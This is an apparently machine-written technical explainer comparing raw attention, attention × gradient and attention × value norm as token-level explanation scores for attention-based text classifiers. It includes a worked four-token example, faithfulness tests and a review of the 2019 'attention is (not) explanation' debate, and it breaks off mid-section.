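# Raw attention, attention times gradient and attention times value norm as explanation scores

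## Attention layers and what an explanation score claims

An attention layer in a neural network takes a sequence of vectors, one for each word or word piece of a text, gives each vector a weight, and adds the vectors up in proportion to their weights. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced additive attention for machine translation, and attention has since become standard in networks that process language. Because the weights are easy to extract and display as a heat map over the text, many researchers have used them to explain predictions, assuming that a prediction depends mostly on the words with the largest weights. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the debate over that assumption, which began with two opposing papers in 2019.

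Three simple scores use the attention weight. Raw attention is the weight itself. Attention × gradient multiplies the weight by the rate at which the output changes with it, and attention × value norm multiplies the weight by the length of the value vector it scales. All three give local explanations, which concern one prediction on one text and not the behaviour of the model as a whole.

### From a text to a prediction

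Consider a classifier that takes a film review and returns a number y, high for praise and low for criticism. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe the usual design. The computation runs in this order:

1. Software splits the review into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector of numbers, its embedding, from a learned table.
2. An encoder turns the embeddings into encoder states h_1, …, h_n, one vector per position. The encoder can be an LSTM, which processes the text one token after another, a CNN, which combines each token with its close neighbours, or a transformer layer, which can combine each token with all the others.
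3. A scoring function assigns each position a single number, the energy e_i.
4. The softmax function converts the energies into attention weights: α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j). The weights are positive and sum to 1.
5. The layer multiplies each weight by a value vector v_i and adds up the results. The sum, c = Σ α_i v_i, is the context vector.
6. The readout g, which is everything after the attention layer, turns the context vector into the output y. In the simplest case y = w·c + b, where w is a learned vector, b is a learned constant, and the dot means multiplying two vectors component by component and adding up the products.

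The softmax makes each token's weight depend on the energies of all the tokens. Adding the same number to every energy leaves the weights unchanged, while raising one token's energy by 1 multiplies its weight relative to each of the others by about 2.72. A token can therefore have a large weight because its own energy is high or because the other tokens' energies are low. In a text of one token, the weight is always 1.

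### Query, key and value

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes attention in terms of queries, keys and values. The query q is the vector that the scoring function in step 3 compares with every position. The key k_i represents position i in that comparison, and the value v_i represents that position in the weighted sum. In many additive-attention models, the encoder state h_i is both key and value.

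The query's source depends on the task. In Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system, the query is the state of the decoder (the part of the network that produces the translation) just before it generates the next word. In question answering, it can be a vector representing the question. A plain text classifier has no second text to supply the query, so the query is often a learned vector. *Improving Attention Mechanism with Query-Value Interaction* (2020) lists this as one of the two usual choices for additive attention.

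Additive attention computes the energy as

e_i = w1·tanh(W2 k_i + W3 q)

W2 and W3 are learned matrices that bring the key and the query to a common size, tanh squeezes each component of their sum into the range from −1 to 1, and the learned vector w1 reduces the result to one number. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this equivalently as joining the query and the key end to end and feeding them to a small neural network with one hidden layer. If the query is the same for every text, W3 q is constant and the energies differ only because of the keys. Scaled dot-product attention, the form used in transformers, takes the dot product of the query and the key and divides it by the square root of their dimension. It is faster in practice because it reduces to matrix multiplication.

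The formula for an attention weight includes the key and the query but not the value vector v_i or the readout. The weight therefore determines how much of v_i enters the context vector, but not how large v_i is or what the readout does with it. The gradient and the value norm each add part of this missing information.

The gradient of y with respect to α_i, written ∂y/∂α_i, is the rate at which the output y changes when α_i alone increases slightly. If it equals 3, raising the weight by 0.01 raises y by about 0.03; if it equals −3, the same step lowers y by about 0.03. The norm of a vector v_i, written ‖v_i‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared components. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions, but both have norm 5. Unlike the gradient, the norm is never negative and does not depend on the readout.

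### What a score claims

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter more to the model's decision. The simplest version of this claim is a ranking. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, state it for attention weights: an item with a higher weight than another is presumably more important to the output.

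A score that can be negative adds a claim about polarity, that is, whether the token raises or lowers the output. Raw attention and attention × value norm are never negative, so they only rank tokens, while attention × gradient can give both a ranking and a direction. Suppose a model classifies the review "superb acting, dreadful plot" as positive. "Dreadful" may well be one of the most influential words, but it lowers the output. A reader who sees it highlighted on an unsigned heat map could easily think it supported the positive classification. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore ask that the size of a score match the token's importance and that its sign match the direction of the token's effect.

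Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the same scores can be read as a forecast of how much the output would change, as a ranking, or merely as a way to select a few top features. The forecast is the most demanding reading because the amounts must be right as well as the order. The numbers don't determine which reading applies, so anyone who tests a score has to choose one first.

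Attention weights rank vectors inside the network, but a heat map displays that ranking on words. A vector's weight belongs to its word alone only if each encoder state depends on no other token. In Bahdanau and colleagues' system, each state contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its position. In a review that contains "not good", the state at "good" may already include the negation, so a high weight there would reflect both words even though the map colours only "good".

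Serrano and Smith found signs of this effect in 2019. They removed encoder states from trained text classifiers, one after another, until the predicted class changed. Models without an encoder needed the fewest removals, models with a narrow convolutional encoder needed more, and models with a recurrent encoder that ran over the full text needed far more. They concluded that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words across many positions. They tested only the importance of the states that enter the attention layer, to separate that layer's effects from the encoder's. They consider ranking these states correctly the lowest standard that attention should meet. Claims about the importance of the original words need separate evidence.

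### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing the two. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust a prediction that was based on something else.

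They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted content words would signal a correct answer. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. On this argument, user performance cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Human opinion of the explanation cannot establish it either, because a person who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model.

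Agreement with passages that people mark as evidence has a similar problem, because a model may rely on words that no annotator would choose. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that human-marked passages do not necessarily score well on faithfulness measures, in experiments with models from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a transformer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies by definition and so loses information, which means a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a score is for a given model, task or type of input.

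### Removal tests

Most faithfulness tests remove a token and observe the output. If a score ranks the token as important, the prediction should change. Liu and colleagues average the results of three removal methods: deleting the token from the text, replacing it with a neutral mask token, and setting its attention weight to zero. After zeroing a weight, one can leave the other weights unchanged (plain removal) or rescale them to sum to 1 (renormalised removal). Serrano and Smith rescale because the context vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

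A decision flip occurs when removing items changes the class that the model predicts. To compare rankings, Serrano and Smith remove items from the top of each ranking downwards and record how many they must remove before the decision flips. A ranking is better if it takes fewer removals to flip the decision.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, define the other two in terms of probability. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the set of tokens that the explanation selects. Then

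comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Both formulas measure the model's confidence in the class it predicted on the full text. High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence without the selected tokens, as it should if they mattered. A negative value means that it became more confident. For sufficiency, a low value is good, because it means that the selected tokens alone preserve the prediction. The name is easy to misread, and *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* reverses the subtraction so that higher is better.

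The two measures can disagree. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", either of which can replace the other, and "truly", which strengthens the praise but means little alone. The model gives the full review a probability of 0.9 of being positive. The remaining figures are invented for illustration:

| Selected word | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
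|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| truly | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

"Truly" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, but "superb" is better by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible in general. They consider neither measure wrong, because comprehensiveness tests whether tokens were needed and sufficiency tests whether they were enough. In their view, the choice between the measures has to depend on how the explanation will be used.

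Both measures require a set of tokens, so a list of scores first needs a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average over these levels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a coarser variant that averages changes in the prediction instead of drops in probability.

These measures let DeYoung and colleagues compare faithfulness and plausibility directly. In 2019 they tested attention weights on seven datasets against LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input. On five of the datasets, attention agreed better than LIME with the passages annotators had marked, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies the same measures to current language models, using rankings from LIME and a related method.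 It justifies the choice of these methods partly by the weaker comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations in the earlier benchmark.

In a removal test, a text with tokens removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may then change more because the input is unusual than because the token is missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions within a set tolerance and the interventions are of a kind that the model's training covered. Few ordinary classifiers are likely to meet the second condition, so a poor result in a removal test does not always mean that the score is flawed.

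### Where the three scores come from

The use of raw attention as an explanation goes back to Bahdanau and colleagues, who read the weights as soft alignments between the words of a sentence and its translation. When their system translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weights correctly linked "zone" to "Area", two words further on. Serrano and Smith multiplied attention weights by their gradients to get a second ranking to compare with the ranking by weight alone. The product of attention and value norm comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), who observed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a near-zero vector adds almost nothing to the sum, however large its weight. Liu and colleagues labelled the three scores RawAtt, AttGrad and AttIN, grouped them as "generic" attention-based methods that suit any attention model, and compared them in a test of whether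 the sign of the largest score is correct.

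## How to compute the three scores in additive attention

Each score gives one number per token:

- raw attention: α_i
- attention × gradient: α_i · ∂y/∂α_i
- attention × value norm: α_i‖v_i‖

To compute them:

1. Run the model on the text and keep the attention weights α_i and the value vectors v_i. Turn off dropout (the random silencing of units during training) so that the weights are the same on every run.
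2. Choose a single number y to explain. This is usually the logit of one class, the model's score for that class before a softmax or sigmoid function turns it into a probability.
3. Differentiate y with respect to each α_i, treating every weight as a free variable. That means letting one weight change while the others stay put, even though the softmax would never allow this.
4. Compute the length ‖v_i‖ of each value vector.
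5. Multiply each weight by its derivative to get attention × gradient, and by the length to get attention × value norm.

In pseudocode, where `@` is matrix multiplication and `*` multiplies element by element:

```
h = encoder(embed(tokens))           # one encoder state per token
k, v = key_map(h), value_map(h)      # in many models both are simply h
e = tanh(k @ W2.T + W3 @ q) @ w1     # energies
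alpha = softmax(e)                   # attention weights
c = alpha @ v                        # context vector
y = readout(c)                       # the number to explain

grad = gradient(y, alpha)            # one derivative per token

raw_attention       = alpha
attention_gradient  = alpha * grad
attention_valuenorm = alpha * row_lengths(v)
```

Libraries such as PyTorch compute the derivative automatically, working backwards from y to the weights. They can stop there, so the calculation skips the softmax and the encoder and takes little compute. Liu and colleagues write ∇α for the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, although the notation looks like a gradient of the weights themselves.

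### A four-token example

In this hypothetical example, a model reads a restaurant review with four tokens: a full stop, "friendly", "awful" and "waiter". The output y is the logit for "negative review". The readout is y = w·c + b with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so y is the first component of the context vector c. The model computes keys separately from values, so you cannot infer a token's value vector from its attention weight.

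The scoring function has a single hidden unit with w1 = 2. For each token, W2 k_i + W3 q is therefore one number, the pre-activation. Applying tanh and doubling the result gives the energy:

| Token | Pre-activation | Energy e_i | exp(e_i) | α_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.854 | 1.386 | 4.00 | 0.4 |
| friendly | 0.362 | 0.694 | 2.00 | 0.2 |
| awful | 0.617 | 1.098 | 3.00 | 0.3 |
| waiter | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.1 |

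The exponentials add up to 10, and dividing by that total gives the weights. With the value vectors listed in the next table, the context vector is

c = 0.4·(0.1, 0.1) + 0.2·(−2, 0) + 0.3·(3, 0) + 0.1·(0.5, 10) = (0.59, 1.04)

and y = 0.59. A sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.64 that the review is negative.

To check a gradient by hand, or to test an implementation, change one weight slightly and recompute y. Here are all the scores, with the highest of each kind in bold:

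| Token | v_i | ‖v_i‖ | ∂y/∂α_i | Raw attention | Attention × gradient | Attention × value norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.141 | 0.1 | **0.40** | 0.04 | 0.057 |
| friendly | (−2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| awful | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| waiter | (0.5, 10) | 10.01 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | **1.00** |

Each score ranks a different token first. The full stop has the largest weight, but its value vector is so short that it barely affects the output. "Waiter" has by far the longest value vector, but nearly all of that length lies in the component that the readout does not use. "Awful" contributes the most to y, although it has neither the largest weight nor the longest vector.

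"Friendly" lowers y by 0.40, so attention × gradient ranks it second by absolute size but last by signed value. Serrano and Smith sort by signed value, from highest to lowest, which suits a search for tokens that support a decision. Liu and colleagues use absolute size to pick the token whose sign they test. Any report of an attention × gradient ranking should state which order it uses.

### How the scores are related

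The context vector is a weighted sum, so a small increase in α_i moves it along v_i: ∂c/∂α_i = v_i. Let ∇g(c) be the readout gradient, the vector whose components are the rates at which y changes with each component of c. The chain rule then gives

∂y/∂α_i = ∇g(c) · v_i

For the linear readout in the example, ∇g(c) is w, so the gradient for "waiter" is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 10 = 0.5, as in the table. Computing it doesn't require automatic differentiation.

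Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, derive the same quantity differently. They write the output of a linear readout as an attention-weighted sum of one number per token, the dot product of the token's vector with w. They call this number the token's polarity score because its sign shows which class the token favours. Their analysis focuses on scaled dot-product attention, but this step doesn't depend on how the model computes its weights. Attention × gradient is the token's polarity score times its attention weight, and these products add up to the output: 0.04 − 0.40 + 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.59. If b were not zero, they would add up to y − b.

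With a curved readout, such as one with another hidden layer, ∇g(c) depends on the whole text through c. Attention × gradient then estimates each token's contribution from the slope at one point, and the scores need not add up to y. It is a case of input × gradient, a general method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. Here the inputs are the attention weights. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes input × gradient as a first-order Taylor approximation, which is a straight-line estimate of how the output changes when the input changes. Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of language models rediscovered the method under the name attribution patching.

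The value norm enters through the geometry of the dot product. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If θ_i is the angle between v_i and the readout gradient, then

α_i · ∂y/∂α_i = α_i ‖v_i‖ ‖∇g(c)‖ cos θ_i

The cosine is 1 when the value vector points in the direction that raises y fastest, 0 when it is perpendicular to that direction, and −1 when it points the opposite way. In the example, it is 0.71 for the full stop, −1 for "friendly", 1 for "awful" and 0.05 for "waiter".

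The gradient's length ‖∇g(c)‖ is the same for every token in a text, so it cannot change their order. Attention × value norm keeps the attention weight and the value vector's length but drops the angle between the value vector and the gradient, so it also loses the sign. Raw attention uses only the weight.

The same product appears in a current method for language models. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduce Grad-ELLM and apply it to Llama and Mistral models. At each layer that they include, they differentiate the logit of the next token with respect to the output of the attention layer, then take the dot product of that gradient with each weighted value vector. Two changes separate the result from attention × gradient:

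- In place of the softmax weights, which they consider too sharply peaked, they use the similarities between query and keys, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- They replace negative scores with zero.

For the four energies in the example, the rescaled weights would be 1, 0.50, 0.79 and 0. "Awful" would still come first, with a score of 2.38. "Friendly" would get zero because its score is negative, and "waiter" would get zero because its energy is the lowest in the text. A zero in such a map can therefore mean that a token counted against the prediction rather than that it had no effect.

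### When the shortcuts rank correctly

For a linear readout, α_i · ∂y/∂α_i is exactly the token's term in the sum that makes up y, so it is a natural standard for the other two scores. Each of them is a shortcut that gives the right order under a condition:

- Attention × value norm ranks tokens by the size of their contribution if |cos θ_i| is the same for all of them. To get the signed order right as well, cos θ_i itself must be the same for all tokens and positive.
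- Raw attention ranks them by size if the product ‖v_i‖·|cos θ_i| is the same for all tokens. For the signed order, ‖v_i‖ cos θ_i must be constant and positive, so that every token has the same positive gradient.

These conditions guarantee the right order for any weights. In a particular text, a shortcut can still give the right order despite some variation. If one token has twice the weight of another, raw attention orders the two correctly unless the second token's gradient is more than twice the first's. In the example, the full stop has only a third more weight than "awful", while the gradient for "awful" is 30 times as large.

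Measurements in *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) indicate how nearly constant these quantities are in a real model, the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.1-8B. The paper measures a token's contribution as a weight times a length times a cosine, the same form as the identity above. However, it takes the angle between the value vector and the attention layer's output, where the identity uses the readout gradient. It also divides by the length of that output so that the contributions add up to 1.

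They found that tokens with the same attention weight had value vectors that differed widely in length and angle, especially when the weight was below 0.2. The cosines averaged about 0.01 and were spread on both sides of zero, so value vectors pointed against the output about as often as along it. Among tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explained 45 per cent of the variance in contributions, the weight times the length explained 58 per cent, and the weight times the cosine explained 83 per cent. Attention × value norm therefore leaves out the angle, which matters more than the length in that model.

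These figures concern contributions to a layer's output, which can differ from contributions to a prediction. With the context vector c as the layer's output, Cunningham and Muça Cirone's formula gives the four tokens scores of 0.05 for the full stop, −0.17 for "friendly", 0.37 for "awful" and 0.75 for "waiter". "Waiter" scores highest because it supplies most of c's second component. The scores correctly describe what is in c, but the readout doesn't use that component, so explaining y requires the angle to the readout gradient.

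Papers differ on how much the vectors' lengths, or norms, vary between tokens. In BERT, an earlier transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the norms within an attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) averaged 22 per cent of their mean. In the head with the widest relative spread, norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) excludes the first token because it is often an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but carries little content. It reports that the norms of the other tokens were close enough within each head to treat as constant. *KVCompose* (2025), a method for compressing the keys and values that a language model stores as it reads, reports norms that differ between tokens by a factor of up to about 100.

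The last two findings are compatible if most of the hundredfold range comes from sinks or from differences between heads. In that case, omitting the norm matters little when comparing ordinary tokens within a head, but much more when one of the tokens is a sink. *KVCompose* also tried multiplying attention by the norm when choosing which tokens to keep, but settled on attention alone as simple and reliable. It based that choice on the compressed model's accuracy, and a ranking can be good enough for compression without being a good explanation. Near-constant norms would not be enough to justify raw attention, because its condition also involves the angle.

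### Choosing the output and the derivative

Two implementations of attention × gradient can give different scores for the same model and text because they take the gradient of different outputs. For example, a two-class model with a single logit y predicts "negative" when y is above zero and "positive" when it is below. An explanation of the predicted class uses y for a "negative" prediction and −y for a "positive" one. Using −y instead of y reverses the sign of every score, so readers need to know which class a score refers to before they can interpret its sign.

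Serrano and Smith explain the predicted class's probability after the softmax, whereas the example explains the logit. With two classes and a single logit, using the probability multiplies every score in a text by the same factor, p(1 − p), where p is the probability. In the example the factor is 0.23, so the score of "awful" falls from 0.90 to 0.21 and the ranking does not change. The scores also no longer add up to the output, since their sum is 0.135 and the probability is 0.64.

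The effect on comparisons between texts is larger. If another review had a logit of 6, its probability would be 0.998 and the factor about 0.0025. A token that added the same 0.90 to the logit would score only 0.002. A reader comparing the two heat maps could conclude that no word mattered in the second review, when its scores were small only because the probability was so close to 1.

With more than two classes, the choice can change the ranking too. Serrano and Smith's datasets have five or ten. Let y_k be the logit of class k and p_k its probability. Then

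∂p_k/∂α_i = p_k (∂y_k/∂α_i − Σ_j p_j ∂y_j/∂α_i)

The term in brackets compares the token's effect on class k with its average effect on all classes, weighted by their probabilities. A token that raises every logit by the same amount has a positive gradient for y_k but a gradient of zero for p_k. The probability, or the difference between two logits, is therefore better for explaining why the model favours one class over another, since the gradient of y_k only measures the token's effect on the score of class k.

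The derivative itself also needs care. Treating the weights as free variables means differentiating with respect to α_i. A programmer who differentiates with respect to the energies instead gets

∂y/∂e_i = α_i (∂y/∂α_i − Σ_j α_j ∂y/∂α_j)

because raising one energy also lowers the other tokens' weights. For the full stop this is 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.59) = −0.196, whereas its attention × gradient score is +0.04. Both numbers are correct. The full stop itself adds slightly to y, but giving it a higher energy would take weight away from the other tokens, whose combined push on y is stronger.

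Jain and Wallace use a different gradient, which is easy to confuse with this one. They differentiate the prediction with respect to the input words while holding the attention weights fixed, to find out how the prediction changes with the words themselves. If we instead differentiate with respect to the value vector v_i, still holding the weights fixed, the derivative is α_i ∇g(c). Its dot product with v_i is α_i ∇g(c)·v_i, which is attention × gradient. The score is therefore both the weight times the gradient with respect to the weight and the dot product of the value vector with the gradient with respect to that vector.

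Under either reading, attention × gradient covers only one of the two routes by which a token can affect the output. It includes the token's value vector but not the token's influence on the attention weights through its key, so a token gets no credit for drawing attention towards itself or away from others. Designers of newer attribution methods also have to choose whether to include the route through the weights. *Matryoshka attribution* includes two versions of a method called RelP, one that treats the attention weights as constants and one that lets the gradient flow back through the queries and keys.

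### Which vector the norm measures

Liu and colleagues call the third score attention times "input norm", by which they mean the norm of the transformed vector that α_i multiplies inside the attention module. The name could be misread as the length of the word embedding. An embedding still has to pass through the encoder and any value mapping, so its length is a poor guide to how far the token moves the context vector. In the same paper, they also test input × gradient, where "input" does mean what enters the model.

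Other terms also vary between papers, so it is safer to go by the formulas. Serrano and Smith, like Sun and Lu, use "context vector" for the learned vector that helps to score each position, not for the weighted sum c. Sun and Lu use "attention score" for the energy, while *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) uses it for the weight after the softmax.

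In a transformer, one can take the norm of the value vector before or after the output projection, the matrix that maps each head's weighted sum of value vectors back into the main stream of the model. Because the projection is linear, one can equally apply it to each value vector before summing. *KVCompose* distinguishes the two norms, which can rank tokens differently because the matrix may stretch some directions and shrink others. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the vector after the projection, as do Cunningham and Muça Cirone. This is the better default because the projected vector is what the head adds to the model's computation. Attention × gradient avoids the choice because the dot product of gradient and vector is the same on either side of the projection, as long as both come from the same side.

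When the encoder state h_i is both key and value, as in Chrysostomou and Aletras's models, ‖v_i‖ equals ‖h_i‖. A token's weight then depends on its value vector, unlike in the example.

If the encoder is an LSTM, every entry of that vector lies between −1 and 1, because an LSTM computes its state by multiplying a tanh, which stays in that range, by a gate between 0 and 1. A state with 256 entries therefore has a norm below 16, the square root of 256. The "waiter" vector has an entry of 10, so it could not be the direct output of an LSTM.

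The bound limits how long a vector can be, but a state can still be close to zero, so the ratio between two norms has no upper limit. The bound also doesn't prevent the scores from disagreeing. In the example, dividing all four value vectors by 11 brings every entry into the permitted range, and multiplying w by 11 keeps the output at 0.59. Each score still puts the same token first.

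## Reading raw attention weights as importance

A heat map of raw attention requires no extra computation, because the model already computes the weights when it makes a prediction. The weights are also part of the model's own computation, unlike LIME's scores, which come from a separate model. A small weight also limits how much a token can contribute. If the value vectors are LSTM states, every entry of v_i lies between −1 and 1. With a linear readout, the token's term α_i w·v_i then cannot exceed α_i times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries.

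In the rescaled four-token example, where w = (11, 0), this limit is 1.1 for "waiter" and 4.4 for the full stop, while their actual terms are 0.05 and 0.04. A token with a weight close to zero therefore added little through its own vector. A large weight shows only that the vector could have added a lot, so it does not support the inference that readers of heat maps usually want to make, that the word is important.

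### The tests of 2019

Jain and Wallace tested that inference on three kinds of task: binary text classification (film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, news topics, hospital discharge summaries), question answering, and natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that read the text in opposite directions, followed by additive attention. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

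To check agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention and compared the result with two other rankings. One used the size of the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other used leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how far the output moves. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Full agreement gives 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The table shows the range of mean values across datasets and classes:

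| Encoder | Attention compared with | Lowest mean τ | Highest mean τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | gradient | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| BiLSTM | leave-one-out | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| averaging | gradient | 0.48 | 0.84 |

The averaging encoder transforms each word without information from its neighbours. Gradients and leave-one-out mostly agreed more with each other than with BiLSTM attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

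Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, and in a long review most pairs consist of two unimportant words. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that this adds noise, but argued that the noise should have lowered the other correlations as well. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) instead used Pearson correlation, which depends more on the largest values. On IMDb film reviews they found a correlation of 0.80 between LSTM attention and gradients, compared with Jain and Wallace's τ of 0.37. The two teams trained their own models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but τ probably understates the agreement on the most highlighted words. On some other datasets the Pearson correlation was low, at 0.19 for pairs of questions from Quora and 0.16 for one of the question-answering sets.

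For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its encoder states and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had held a large share of the attention. Then, for each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output almost the same (within 0.01 for classification). They often found weights that barely overlapped with the originals. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but both gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive.

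The main exception was detecting diabetes from discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the summary are enough to indicate the diagnosis.

In the four-token example, the original weights give an output of 0.59, and so do weights of 0.964 on "waiter", 0.036 on "awful" and 0 on the other two tokens. With n tokens and a linear readout, the weights must satisfy only two equations, one making them sum to 1 and one fixing the output. This leaves them free to vary in n − 2 directions, as long as none becomes negative. Alternative weights are therefore common in long texts with a single output number, whether or not the original weights were informative.

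### Why the encoder matters

The gap between the two encoders in the table follows partly from the formula for the gradient. Let x_i be the embedding of word i, and let J_ji be the matrix of derivatives of encoder state h_j with respect to x_i. If the encoder states are the value vectors and the weights stay fixed, then

∂y/∂x_i = Σ_j α_j J_jiᵀ ∇g(c)

In the averaging encoder, h_j depends on x_i only when j = i, so only one term remains in the gradient for x_i, and α_i is a factor of it. This guarantees some agreement between attention and gradient. In a BiLSTM, word i can influence every state, so its gradient is a sum of terms weighted by all the α_j, not just α_i.

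Leave-one-out has no such built-in factor, because the model recomputes everything after the deletion. Even so, attention agreed better with leave-one-out when the model used the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was weaker with recurrent encoders because recurrent states mix information from different words.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly each input word influenced each encoder state. They summarised the mixing in each state as an entropy between 0 (one word has all the influence) and 1 (all words have equal influence). BiLSTM states averaged 0.71 on IMDb reviews and 0.93 on the short sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). These values correspond to an even spread over about 40 words in a review of average length (179 words) and about 15 words in a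 19-word sentence.

They also found that attention correlated more strongly with the importance of the encoder states than with the importance of the input words. That matches Serrano and Smith's removal results. Sparse attention, which replaces the softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero, did not help, and on IMDb the agreement between attention and input importance fell as the attention became sparser. The states behind the few highlighted words can still contain information from the rest of the text, even though the map looks more decisive.

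### When the encoder states are alike

Mixing can also make the states more alike. If all value vectors were the same vector v, the context vector would be v for any weights, because the weights sum to 1. The weights would then have no effect on the prediction.

Mohankumar and colleagues measured how close real models come to this case using conicity, the average cosine between each encoder state and the mean of all the states in the text. In ordinary LSTMs it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for randomly oriented vectors. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output little on several datasets, as Jain and Wallace had found. Punctuation received 28.6 per cent of the attention on Yelp reviews and 34.0 per cent on Amazon reviews, although it made up about 11 per cent of the tokens in each.

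They tried two remedies. The Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state its component along the mean of the earlier states. The Diversity LSTM keeps the usual architecture but adds conicity to the training loss, so that training pushes the states apart. With the second method:

- conicity fell by 71 to 93 per cent, while accuracy changed by between −7.7 and +6.7 per cent of its original value;
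- shuffling the weights changed the output much more, and removing states in order of attention flipped the decision sooner;
- punctuation's share of attention fell to 3.1 per cent on Yelp and 13.8 per cent on Amazon;
- attention on words that a separately trained extractor had found sufficient for the prediction rose by about half.

Annotators also preferred the new heat maps, in 62 per cent of cases for natural language inference and 99 per cent for the simplest question-answering task. Their preference is evidence only of plausibility. The shuffling and removal results bear on faithfulness, and they support the view that similar states were one cause of the problem. The remedy requires training a new model, so it cannot fix the heat maps of a model already in use. It also did not help in every case, since the correlation with gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on natural language inference.

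### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding that attention correlates weakly with other importance measures, but disputed what the alternative weights prove. They argued that a model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with the rest of the network, so weights inserted from outside belong to no trained model. They also argued that attention provides "*an* explanation, not *the* explanation", so the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false. They then proposed four tests and ran them on the binary classification datasets.

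Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each model with attention fixed to the same weight at every position. If accuracy does not drop, the task does not need attention and is a poor test of whether attention explains predictions. F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on distinguishing two types of anaemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. It fell by less than 0.01 on SST and two news datasets. They dropped the news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case. The test shows what a task requires, but a model trained with attention may still rely on its weights even if another model could perform as well without them.

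Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, to see how much attention varies without an adversary. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. For summaries of patients without diabetes, they varied so much between seeds that the very different weights found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.

**Frozen weights.** They trained a simple network that processes each word on its own, and imposed attention weights on it from outside. If the weights of the LSTM model mark useful words, they should help this network too. The resulting F1 scores were:

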